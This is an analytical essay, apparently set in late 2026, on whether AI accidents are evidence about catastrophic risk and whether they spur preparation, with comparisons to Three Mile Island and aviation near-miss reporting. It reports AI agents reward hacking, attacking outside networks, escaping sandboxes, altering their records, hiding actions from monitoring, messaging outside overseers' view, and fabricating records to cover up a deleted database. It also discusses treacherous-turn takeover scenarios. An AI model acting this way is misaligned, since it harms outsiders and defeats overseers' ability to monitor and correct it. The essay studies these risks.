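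Yampolskiy deserves credit for making his prediction early, but an optimist who expected AI to spread to offices, hospitals and roads would also have expected more failures there. The rise in reports therefore has a likelihood ratio near 1. The same is true of the failures he predicted from his general rule that "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X", such as joke-writing software that is sometimes not funny and AI doctors that misdiagnose some patients. He wrote similarly that every security system eventually fails, and that anyone whose system has not failed should wait longer. Like Perrow's theory of normal accidents, this claim is hard to test because no amount of success counts against it.

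His most alarming claim is that a single failure of a superintelligence might leave nobody able to recover, whereas a failure of today's specialized systems does moderate damage. That claim depends on how much power such a machine would have, so changing the number of embarrassing chatbots on the list would not affect its strength.

### More accidents or more use?

The number of AI accidents may grow only because people use AI more. If accidents rise from 100 to 300 a year while use grows tenfold, the rate per use falls by 70%.

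*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the effects of danger, use and reporting on the number of recorded incidents. It uses driverless cars because California requires companies testing them to report both collisions and mileage. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of incidents in the AI Incident Database was roughly flat, while the number per million miles fell. The fall was not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce a trend at least that large about 27% of the time.

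They also compared the database with the collisions reported to the state from 2019 onwards, and found that the two hardly rose and fell together (the correlation was 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). If the database tracks car collisions this poorly, even though they leave visible damage and police reports, it probably tracks accidents inside companies no better. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, also warns that such databases contain too many cases involving large companies in English-speaking countries because they rely on news coverage.

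Nobody has a measure like mileage for chatbots and AI agents, so Trout and colleagues built two indices. One combines news reports, lawsuits and AI companies' disclosures to track incidents. The other combines user numbers, message counts and spending to track use. Both indices start at 1 in 2023. By 2025 the incident index had reached about 3.8 and the use index about 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by roughly 80%.

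The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. When Trout and colleagues left out one data source at a time, the fall ranged from 69% to 89%. But the incident index includes accounts that Anthropic banned and content that OpenAI removed, some of which never harmed anyone, and the trend covers only three years. The improvement was much smaller in the one case where they could compare incidents and use at the same company. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, a fall of about an eighth per message. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a reason to present AI as insurable, though the same report warns insurers about rising dangers.

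It is also hard to decide what counts as one incident. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the OECD's incident monitor sometimes mixes broad news stories with individual events. The AI Incident Database sometimes groups related events under one title. AISI's agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs of a single exercise, and an editor could reasonably record these as 19 incidents, 10 incidents or one.

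The accident rate per use is a good measure of whether machines are becoming more reliable, but it can be a poor measure of the danger to humanity. Suppose one accident in 10,000 becomes a catastrophe. A year with 100 accidents then has about a 1% chance of a catastrophe, and a year with 300 has about a 3% chance, even if each use has become much safer. The rate also doesn't reflect how severe the accidents are. A thousand accidents that cost $1,000 each do less damage than one that costs $1 billion. Trout and colleagues add the same caveat to their own result, and they think AI agents are gaining abilities faster than they are becoming reliable.

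### Bostrom's story of the trucks and drones

Even an accurate accident rate could mislead people about superintelligence. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines AI systems gradually taking over trains, trucks and military drones. Most of this goes well, but occasionally a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic or a drone fires at civilians. Investigators find that the machines made errors of judgement, so engineers build smarter ones. These have fewer accidents, and people conclude that "The smarter the AI, the safer it is".

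The lesson is true of every machine they have seen. Then a group of researchers develops a much more general AI and tests it in a sealed environment, where it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent. Anyone who still objects has to argue against a history of false alarms, a clear trend towards safety, excellent test results and a rich industry. When the researchers let the AI out, it destroys them.

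Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. Greater intelligence makes a machine behave better while it is weak, but makes it more dangerous once it is strong enough to overcome human opposition.

A machine could also become dangerous without ever having lied. Bostrom also imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money, which delights the sponsor. Later it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Before then, it would have passed even a test that detected every lie, because it had nothing to hide.

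*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a simple mathematical model of this problem. In the model, an AI can pass any of a wide class of tests and still have a goal that leads to catastrophe. The paper acknowledges that this shows only that such goals exist, not that training is likely to produce one. The researchers considered assuming that training favours simple goals, but they had no way to specify which goals count as simple, since that depends on the training process.

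The first half of Bostrom's story has roughly come true on the roads, where Waymo's taxis injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. The second half fits 2026 less well, since capable agents misbehaved in tests and often wrote that they were doing something they weren't allowed to do. Their misbehavior is bad news about alignment, but investigators could find out what had happened, which is somewhat reassuring about concealment. The reassurance is limited because some agents altered their records or edited their posts, and because a machine that concealed its aims perfectly would not appear in the evidence.

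### Can calm and accidents both support the fear?

Yampolskiy expects accidents to become more frequent and serious as machines become more capable, while Bostrom describes a scenario in which they become rarer until a disaster happens. Either could be right, but a pessimist who cites Yampolskiy when accidents increase and Bostrom when they decrease leaves no trend that could be reassuring.

Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, explained what is wrong with such reasoning in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. If an observation would make someone more confident in a belief, its absence has to make them less confident. His example is Earl Warren, who argued in 1942, as attorney general of California, that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was an ominous sign that they were preparing something larger. Anyone who counts the lack of sabotage as evidence of such a plan must count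 sabotage as evidence against it, which few people would have done.

The example with 100 worlds follows this rule. Belief in a bad transition rises to 33% in 48 of the worlds and falls to about 8% in the other 52, so the average is still the original 20%. A person who knows that next year's news will make them more worried, whatever that news is, should be more worried today.

The two changes can differ in size. Suppose a rare incident has a 10% chance of happening this year if the transition will be bad and a 1% chance if it will be good. Seeing it would raise the chance of a bad transition from 20% to 71%, but a year without it would lower the chance only to about 18.5%. A pessimist can therefore be greatly alarmed by such an incident and only slightly reassured by a year without one, though that year must reassure them at least a little.

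Warren's argument also has some truth to it, which we can see by considering more than two possibilities. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI is safe, a 30% chance that it is dangerous and clumsy, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous and good at hiding it. A clumsy AI has an 80% chance of causing a revealing incident in a given year, and each of the other two kinds has a 10% chance.

| Possibility | At the start | After an incident | After a calm year |
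|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60% | 19% | 78% |
| Dangerous and clumsy | 30% | 77% | 9% |
| Dangerous and good at hiding it | 10% | 3% | 13% |
| Dangerous, either kind | 40% | 81% | 22% |

A year without accidents makes hidden danger slightly more likely, because it rules out much of the danger from machines clumsy enough to cause accidents. But it makes danger as a whole much less likely. Pessimists may say that such a year makes them more suspicious of concealment, as long as they admit that it lowers their total fear.

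Yudkowsky has been accused of breaking his own rule. *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* discusses his remark that, after learning more about a subject, he has sometimes realized he should have predicted that almost any specific fact would move him the same way. The remark is consistent with the rule if it describes a mistake seen in hindsight. For example, someone who started out too optimistic about a war might find that every report from the front made them more pessimistic. The remedy is to correct the view at once, after which the next report could be better or worse than expected.

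So the apocalyptic vision is partly testable. A forecast that present training methods will often produce AI systems with unintended goals could prove wrong, for example if agents stopped cheating as they became more capable. The forecast of a perfectly concealed danger is much harder to test. Bostrom suggests that an AI might deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way, so that engineers think they have learned something and put more trust in its successor. If calm, accidents and repairs are equally likely with or without a hidden plot, none of them is evidence for one. Researchers would need other evidence, which they might get by finding a way to read a network's plans from the numbers inside it.

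### Only one try?

Yudkowsky and Soares have a different reason for distrusting experience. They divide the development of AI into a time before it can kill everyone and a time after. According to the online supplement to their book, quoted in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, developers must align an AI in the first period, and the alignment must still hold in the second. They can never thoroughly test their methods under the conditions of the second period, because a failed test would kill everyone.

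An engineer who could test a new bridge only with bicycles would be in a similar position. The bicycles might reveal a loose plank, but a truck could break the bridge in a way that no bicycle would. The problem is harder with a machine that can detect when people are testing it, because unlike a bridge, it may perform better during tests than in ordinary use.

Weak AI systems sometimes provide little evidence about stronger ones. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found only weak evidence of goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but produces the wrong behavior in new situations. The review could not determine whether the evidence was weak because the problem would never affect AI systems, or because it would affect only systems that pursued goals more strongly than those of 2023. It called the overall case for risk from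 misaligned, power-seeking AI "concerning but inconclusive".

*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* answers the one-try argument by saying that engineers can test the bridge with motorcycles, cars and vans before they send a truck across. It argues that AI will improve continuously and become superhuman at different skills at different times, so developers can learn from each system about both dangers and remedies. It adds that people will have better AI to help them with defence and research, so a new system will face a better-equipped humanity than that of 2025. The essay calls Yudkowsky and Soares's division into before and after "anti empirical", because they could always dismiss any success in aligning AI as belonging to the time before.

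This last complaint is fair if they treat present evidence as worthless. If successes with weak systems have a likelihood ratio of 1, so must failures, and the attack on Hugging Face would not support their book. They could more consistently say that successes and failures with weak systems are both some evidence, but weaker evidence as the gap grows.

One commenter accepts that progress may be gradual but thinks the problem remains. At some point AI systems would go from having a small chance of taking over to being almost certain to succeed, which would put them in a new situation even if their abilities had grown smoothly. The commenter adds that people might get a warning first, because an AI with only a 10% chance of success might still try to take over if it expected its developers to replace it soon with a more powerful system that had other goals.

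Gradual progress helps mainly if people notice the failures along the way. Suppose developers take ten steps from today's AI to one that could take over, and their methods have a 95% chance of still working at each step. If they detect and repair every failure before the last step, only that step can be fatal, and the chance of avoiding disaster is 95%. If failures stay hidden and persist, the methods must work at all ten steps, and the chance falls to about 60%. The intermediate cases that optimists rely on are therefore much less useful if machines learn to conceal their faults early.

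The time available for each repair also matters. In the comments on *The Problem*, an essay that presents the pessimists' case, one of its defenders agrees that slow progress would improve the prospects of research on controlling AI, but is pessimistic about relying on perhaps three years of near-human-level AI to produce the breakthroughs. Brooks expects a long period of change instead of a sudden event, so he would presumably expect much more time than that.

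Lawfare, a website on law and national security, lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: what will happen before the first superhuman AI, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity. Researchers disagreed widely about the danger even before today's agents existed. In an informal 2021 survey of AI safety researchers, cited in Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory*, some put the chance of serious risks from misalignment below 5% and others above 95%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that customers and regulators would press companies to get rid of unaligned systems. That pressure should work well on faults that customers can see.

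### Sorting accidents by cause

The cause of an accident is often a better guide to the future than the amount of damage. If a more capable machine with the same goal would have avoided the accident, it was a blunder. If the more capable machine would have done the same thing more effectively, the fault was in the goal or in the limits people set on how to pursue it.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly treats competence and intent as separate properties of a risk. In its scenario of a sudden loss of control, the AI must be competent enough to carry out a plan that ends in catastrophe, but it does not have to intend the harm.

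| Accident | What went wrong | Probable effect of greater ability alone |
|---|---|---|
| Factory robot, 1979 | Could not detect a worker | Prevents it |
| Uber test car, 2018 | Did not recognize a pedestrian | Prevents it |
| Air Canada's chatbot, 2022 | Invented a refund policy | Makes it less likely |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Trading programs reacted to one another | Uncertain |
| CoastRunners program, 2016 | Collected points instead of finishing the race | Makes it more likely |
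| Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | Agents attacked outsiders to learn about a scoring program | Makes it more damaging |

The first three accidents suggest that the machines involved had limited ability. If such blunders are common, they are weak evidence that machines are not about to start an intelligence explosion, since a system that cannot handle a refund is probably unable to design its successor. They provide almost no evidence about what goals a superintelligence would pursue, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian hits her whether its designers gave it good goals or bad ones. Blunders can still be evidence about people. Uber was willing to rely on one bored operator, and people with the same habits may one day supervise far more powerful systems.

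The Flash Crash does not fit either category well, because no single program needed to be incompetent or to have a bad goal. Trout and colleagues list failures among several agents as a separate type. They describe an experiment in which two AI agents each correctly recognized a scam, but agreed with each other instead of checking independently, and became overconfident about the safety of the system they were overseeing. Making each agent better at spotting scams would not have fixed this overconfidence, since both had already spotted the scam.

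The boat program and the agents of July 2026 are examples of ability without alignment. Incompetence is a poor explanation for either, because finishing the race would have been easier than finding the lagoon, and the agents could have admitted that a task was impossible instead of breaking into another company. These cases bear on the pessimists' claim that training does not reliably give a system the intended goal, so their likelihood ratio is probably above 1. The size of the ratio depends on how often developers who eventually succeed at alignment would see such failures first. An optimist can expect quite a few, much as the engineers who made flying safe had earlier built aircraft that crashed.

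Scoring well on a test is also a much narrower goal than gaining lasting power. Once the task is over, an agent that broke rules to complete it may have no further use for the access it gained. An agent that kept its access afterwards, or accepted a low score to have more influence later, would be stronger evidence for the apocalyptic vision.

Some accidents have more than one cause. Trout and colleagues cite a coding agent, made by the company Replit, that deleted a working database despite instructions to freeze all changes, then invented about 4,000 records to cover up the loss. The deletion could have been a blunder that a better agent might not have made. The fake records are harder to explain as a blunder, and a better agent could have made them more convincing.

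The distinction also suggests a test that could count against either side. Under almost any forecast, blunders should become rarer as AI systems become more capable, so a decline in blunders isn't evidence for either side. Pessimists should worry less if systems also pursue the wrong goal skilfully less often, in situations that reward doing so and where they cannot tell that anyone is watching. AISI's simulation, in which newer models completed more attacks, is fairly close to such a test, though the models may have recognized it as a simulation.

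## Do accidents make people prepare in time?

An accident can provide evidence about the future, but it can also change the future by scaring people into fixing what went wrong. AI researchers call an accident a warning shot if it is small enough to survive and clear enough to make people act.

Before an accident can lead to preparation, people must notice it, report it and find its cause. Those who learn the cause then need both the power and a motive to act on it. If each of these five conditions holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five hold only about a third of the time.

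### Three Mile Island

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at only 9% power and they found the leak in about twenty minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, realized that the same mistake at full power could leave the core without enough water. Early in 1978 he wrote memos urging the company to send its customers new instructions.

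The company had still not sent them on March 28, 1979, when a relief valve stuck open in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel went out when the valve was sent the signal to close, even if the valve stayed open. The operators cut back the cooling water, and about half the core melted, though little radiation escaped. Someone had noticed, reported and explained the earlier near miss, but the people who could have acted on the report did not.

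The meltdown had more effect. In December 1979 the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose inspectors visit each American plant about every two years and grade it. INPO shows the grades to the companies' chief executives but not to the public, and the plants' insurer charges more to plants with bad grades. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the end of the 1990s. INPO doesn't account for all of this improvement, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules.

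The companies had a strong motive, because another meltdown anywhere in the country might have turned the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other". They could also share what they learned with little risk to their business, since most sold electricity in their own territories and hardly competed. But INPO needed a regulator behind it. It criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the company's directors, and the chief executive left.

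### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for reporting such near misses. The Federal Aviation Administration pays for it but does not collect the reports, because pilots were afraid to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA's staff remove the names and warn airlines and airports about hazards. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. The system has received more than two million reports.

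Unlike INPO, which gave companies a reason to improve, NASA's system encourages individuals to admit mistakes. Near misses are also much more common than crashes, so airlines can learn about a hazard before anyone dies.

### Who reports on an AI agent?

AI companies partly share the nuclear industry's motive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that every leading AI company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Anthropic and Meta then revealed within days that their own models had reached outside networks during tests, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

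But OpenAI said in September that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misalignment found during training, testing or use. Outsiders also found things that companies had not made public. CBS News reports that researchers came across roughly 18,000 messages between OpenAI's agents on an obscure German wiki, where the agents had started a message board in May.

Aviation relies on pilots who want to stay alive and can tell NASA what happened. An AI agent has no such motive, and the few agents that considered alerting a human during the Hugging Face attack did not do so. AI companies therefore depend on monitoring. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said in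 October that they had not verified the repairs.

No American regulator can shut down a dangerous training run as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down Peach Bottom. A California law has required the largest AI developers to report certain serious incidents since January 2026, but the state passed it in 2025, so it was not a response to the attack. AI companies also compete much harder than the electricity companies did, so each has more to lose by slowing down or sharing what it knows.

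### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that no event would ever make it respectable to worry that human-level AI was close. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. Of eight groups of three students, only three responded.

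Each student wanted to avoid looking panicky and took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. A fire alarm solves this problem, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky thought that progress in AI would give only ambiguous warnings. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could reasonably conclude that chess was easier than they had thought. They could say the same about Go. He also did not expect experts to know when it was time to act. In 1901, Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. Most of them had just agreed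 that human-level AI was very far off, but after a silence only two answered.

MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his prediction that people who wait for an alarm will not act until it is "too late to help much, in the best case". One reader replied that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. If so, governments and companies could choose a somewhat arbitrary event and rehearse what they would do when it happened.

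An accident is a different kind of signal from a fire alarm. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* uses the term "warning shot" for events such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. An achievement such as a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be a fire alarm if people widely agreed that human-level AI would follow soon after it. The Hugging Face attack was a warning shot because it showed that agents could be dangerous, but it didn't show how close human-level AI was.

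### Worry becomes respectable

In 2026 it became much easier to voice worries about AI in public. That summer, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking for a slowdown. On September 12 Amodei called for slower progress because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because of the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day.

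These were the people whose calm would have reassured everyone else in the smoke-filled room, so Yudkowsky's prediction was too strong. But he was right that the signs would remain open to dispute. He imagined future sceptics saying that no AI could write a computer science paper. AI systems now do a good deal of AI research, yet experts still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. President Trump has continued to support rapid AI development, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

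Embarrassment was also only part of the problem. The students lost nothing by leaving the room, but an AI company that slows down alone may lose its lead. Suppose two companies each gain 10 points if both slow down and nothing if both race. If only one races, it gains 15 and the other loses 5. Each company does 5 points better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both slowed down than if both raced. An alarm that everyone hears would not change these payoffs, but a fine of more than 5 points for racing would make slowing down the better choice.

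OpenAI has made a similar argument. It said a pause in September had hurt it competitively, and Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI wants common standards so that careful companies do not fall behind.

### What had lasted by December 2026

| Response | Who can enforce it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September training pause | OpenAI | Over after 11 days |
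| OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October | OpenAI | AISI had tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Anthropic | At work |
| White House accord | Nobody | Voluntary, with no common auditor |
| Anthropic's delay in training its next model | Anthropic | Due to last until at least January |
| Amodei's proposed federal law | Government, if Congress passes it | A proposal |

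OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in direct response to an accident, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had found and resumed training on October 1, ending the pause after 11 days.

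Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. Withholding a model protects the public from it but does not stop a company from developing the next one.

Under the White House accord of September 29, companies are to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a committee of independent directors in charge. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. Trump also issued an executive order that day, which does bind the government. It directs agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition.

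The accord could become more than a promise, since INPO also began as a voluntary body. But INPO had its own inspectors, an insurer charged plants more for bad grades, and a regulator could close them.

On November 30 Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that no accident prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models to security and safety work, though smaller-scale research continues.

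Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The blogger believes that something was delayed, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but points out that Anthropic kept releasing products. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that outside evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. They might eventually be able to confirm such delays.

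The six-week delay is also short by Amodei's own standard, since he wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His proposed law would go further, requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. He considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

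Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, disagrees. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which the United States cannot manage alone because its lead over China is much shorter. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. Borders also limited oversight of nuclear safety, since INPO had no authority over Soviet reactors, one of which exploded at Chernobyl in 1986.

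The accidents of 2026 led to repairs, disclosures and proposals, but by early December they had not led to a federal law that made any company slow down.

### Can safety make the first disaster worse?

The argument so far assumes that preventing an accident is good. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, ask readers to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only help her climb higher before she falls, so refusing is kinder.

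Their argument about AI has the same form. A serious failure, which they define as one directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is certain to happen eventually. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result, and safety measures postpone the failure until AI is more powerful. So if people should avoid actions they expect to make things worse, they should not provide safety measures.

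A simple model shows how much depends on the certainty of failure. Suppose developers raise an AI system's power one level at a time, and a failure at level 1 does 1 unit of damage, a failure at level 2 does 2, and so on. At each level, the system has a 50% chance of failing without safety measures and a 10% chance with them. Development ends at the first failure, or earlier if people decide the system is powerful enough.

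| When people stop raising its power | Expected damage without safety measures | Expected damage with them |
|---|---|---|
| After level 5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| After level 10 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Never | 2.0 | 10.0 |

With these numbers, safety measures reduce the expected damage if people stop at level 7 or below. If people never stop, the measures make the first failure five times as bad. The argument is therefore a better case for limiting the power of AI than for leaving it unsafe. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences. A limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, like the one OpenAI proposed in November, would limit the damage a failure could do.

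Some safety measures do resemble chalk. OpenAI strengthened its protections against misuse of GPT-6 Astra, judged them sufficient and released the model, its first to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. The most dangerous kind of chalk would be a method that makes weak systems behave well but fails on strong ones, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

An optimist can argue that failure is not certain because safety may improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that causing damage takes hardly any of the precision that near-perfect safety requires. Even if AI helped defenders as much as attackers, one brief lapse could be disastrous, and later lapses would be worse. These are good reasons to expect failures, but they do not make it certain that one will kill 10,000 people.

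Another reply is that people learn from early failures. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if using chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. Their answer overlooks lasting repairs. American reactors have run for decades without another meltdown like the one at Three Mile Island, partly because operators and inspectors learned from it. The precedent is imperfect because AI systems will probably become many times more powerful, which the reactors did not. Cappelen and colleagues also concede that some measures both prevent a failure and limit its harm, like handles fixed to the cliff that the climber can grab as she falls.

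The argument also works only if early failures keep AI weak. A company whose unsafe system fails will usually repair it and try again, because customers want products that work. Refusing to help with safety would then cause more accidents during AI's development without limiting how capable it eventually becomes.

### Accidents on purpose

If small accidents can prevent large ones, someone might be tempted to cause a small one as a warning. Yampolskiy argued against this in 2024, even though he expects failures to become more serious.

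There are good reasons to agree with him. Anyone who deliberately released a harmful AI system would be injuring people without their consent, and could not be sure the damage would stay small. If the public found out, it would have reason to doubt later warnings, including true ones. The accident might also reassure people. Amodei wrote that the Hugging Face attack is easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Someone who wanted a stronger reaction would have to cause more harm, with no guarantee that governments would respond wisely.

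A defender of deliberate accidents could argue that a small harm is worth causing if it prevents human extinction. If an accident that killed 100 people reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would save about 8,000 of the people alive today on average. But an accident could also increase the risk by just as much if it led governments to race for military AI or to hand control to a less careful developer.

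Yampolskiy's position would be harder to defend if it ruled out every staged failure. OpenAI set its agents to break out of their restricted environments, and AISI let models attack simulated targets. Both deliberately gave AI the chance to misbehave so that they could find faults before anyone got hurt. People can dismiss such tests as artificial, but researchers can repeat them, change one condition at a time and check whether a repair works.
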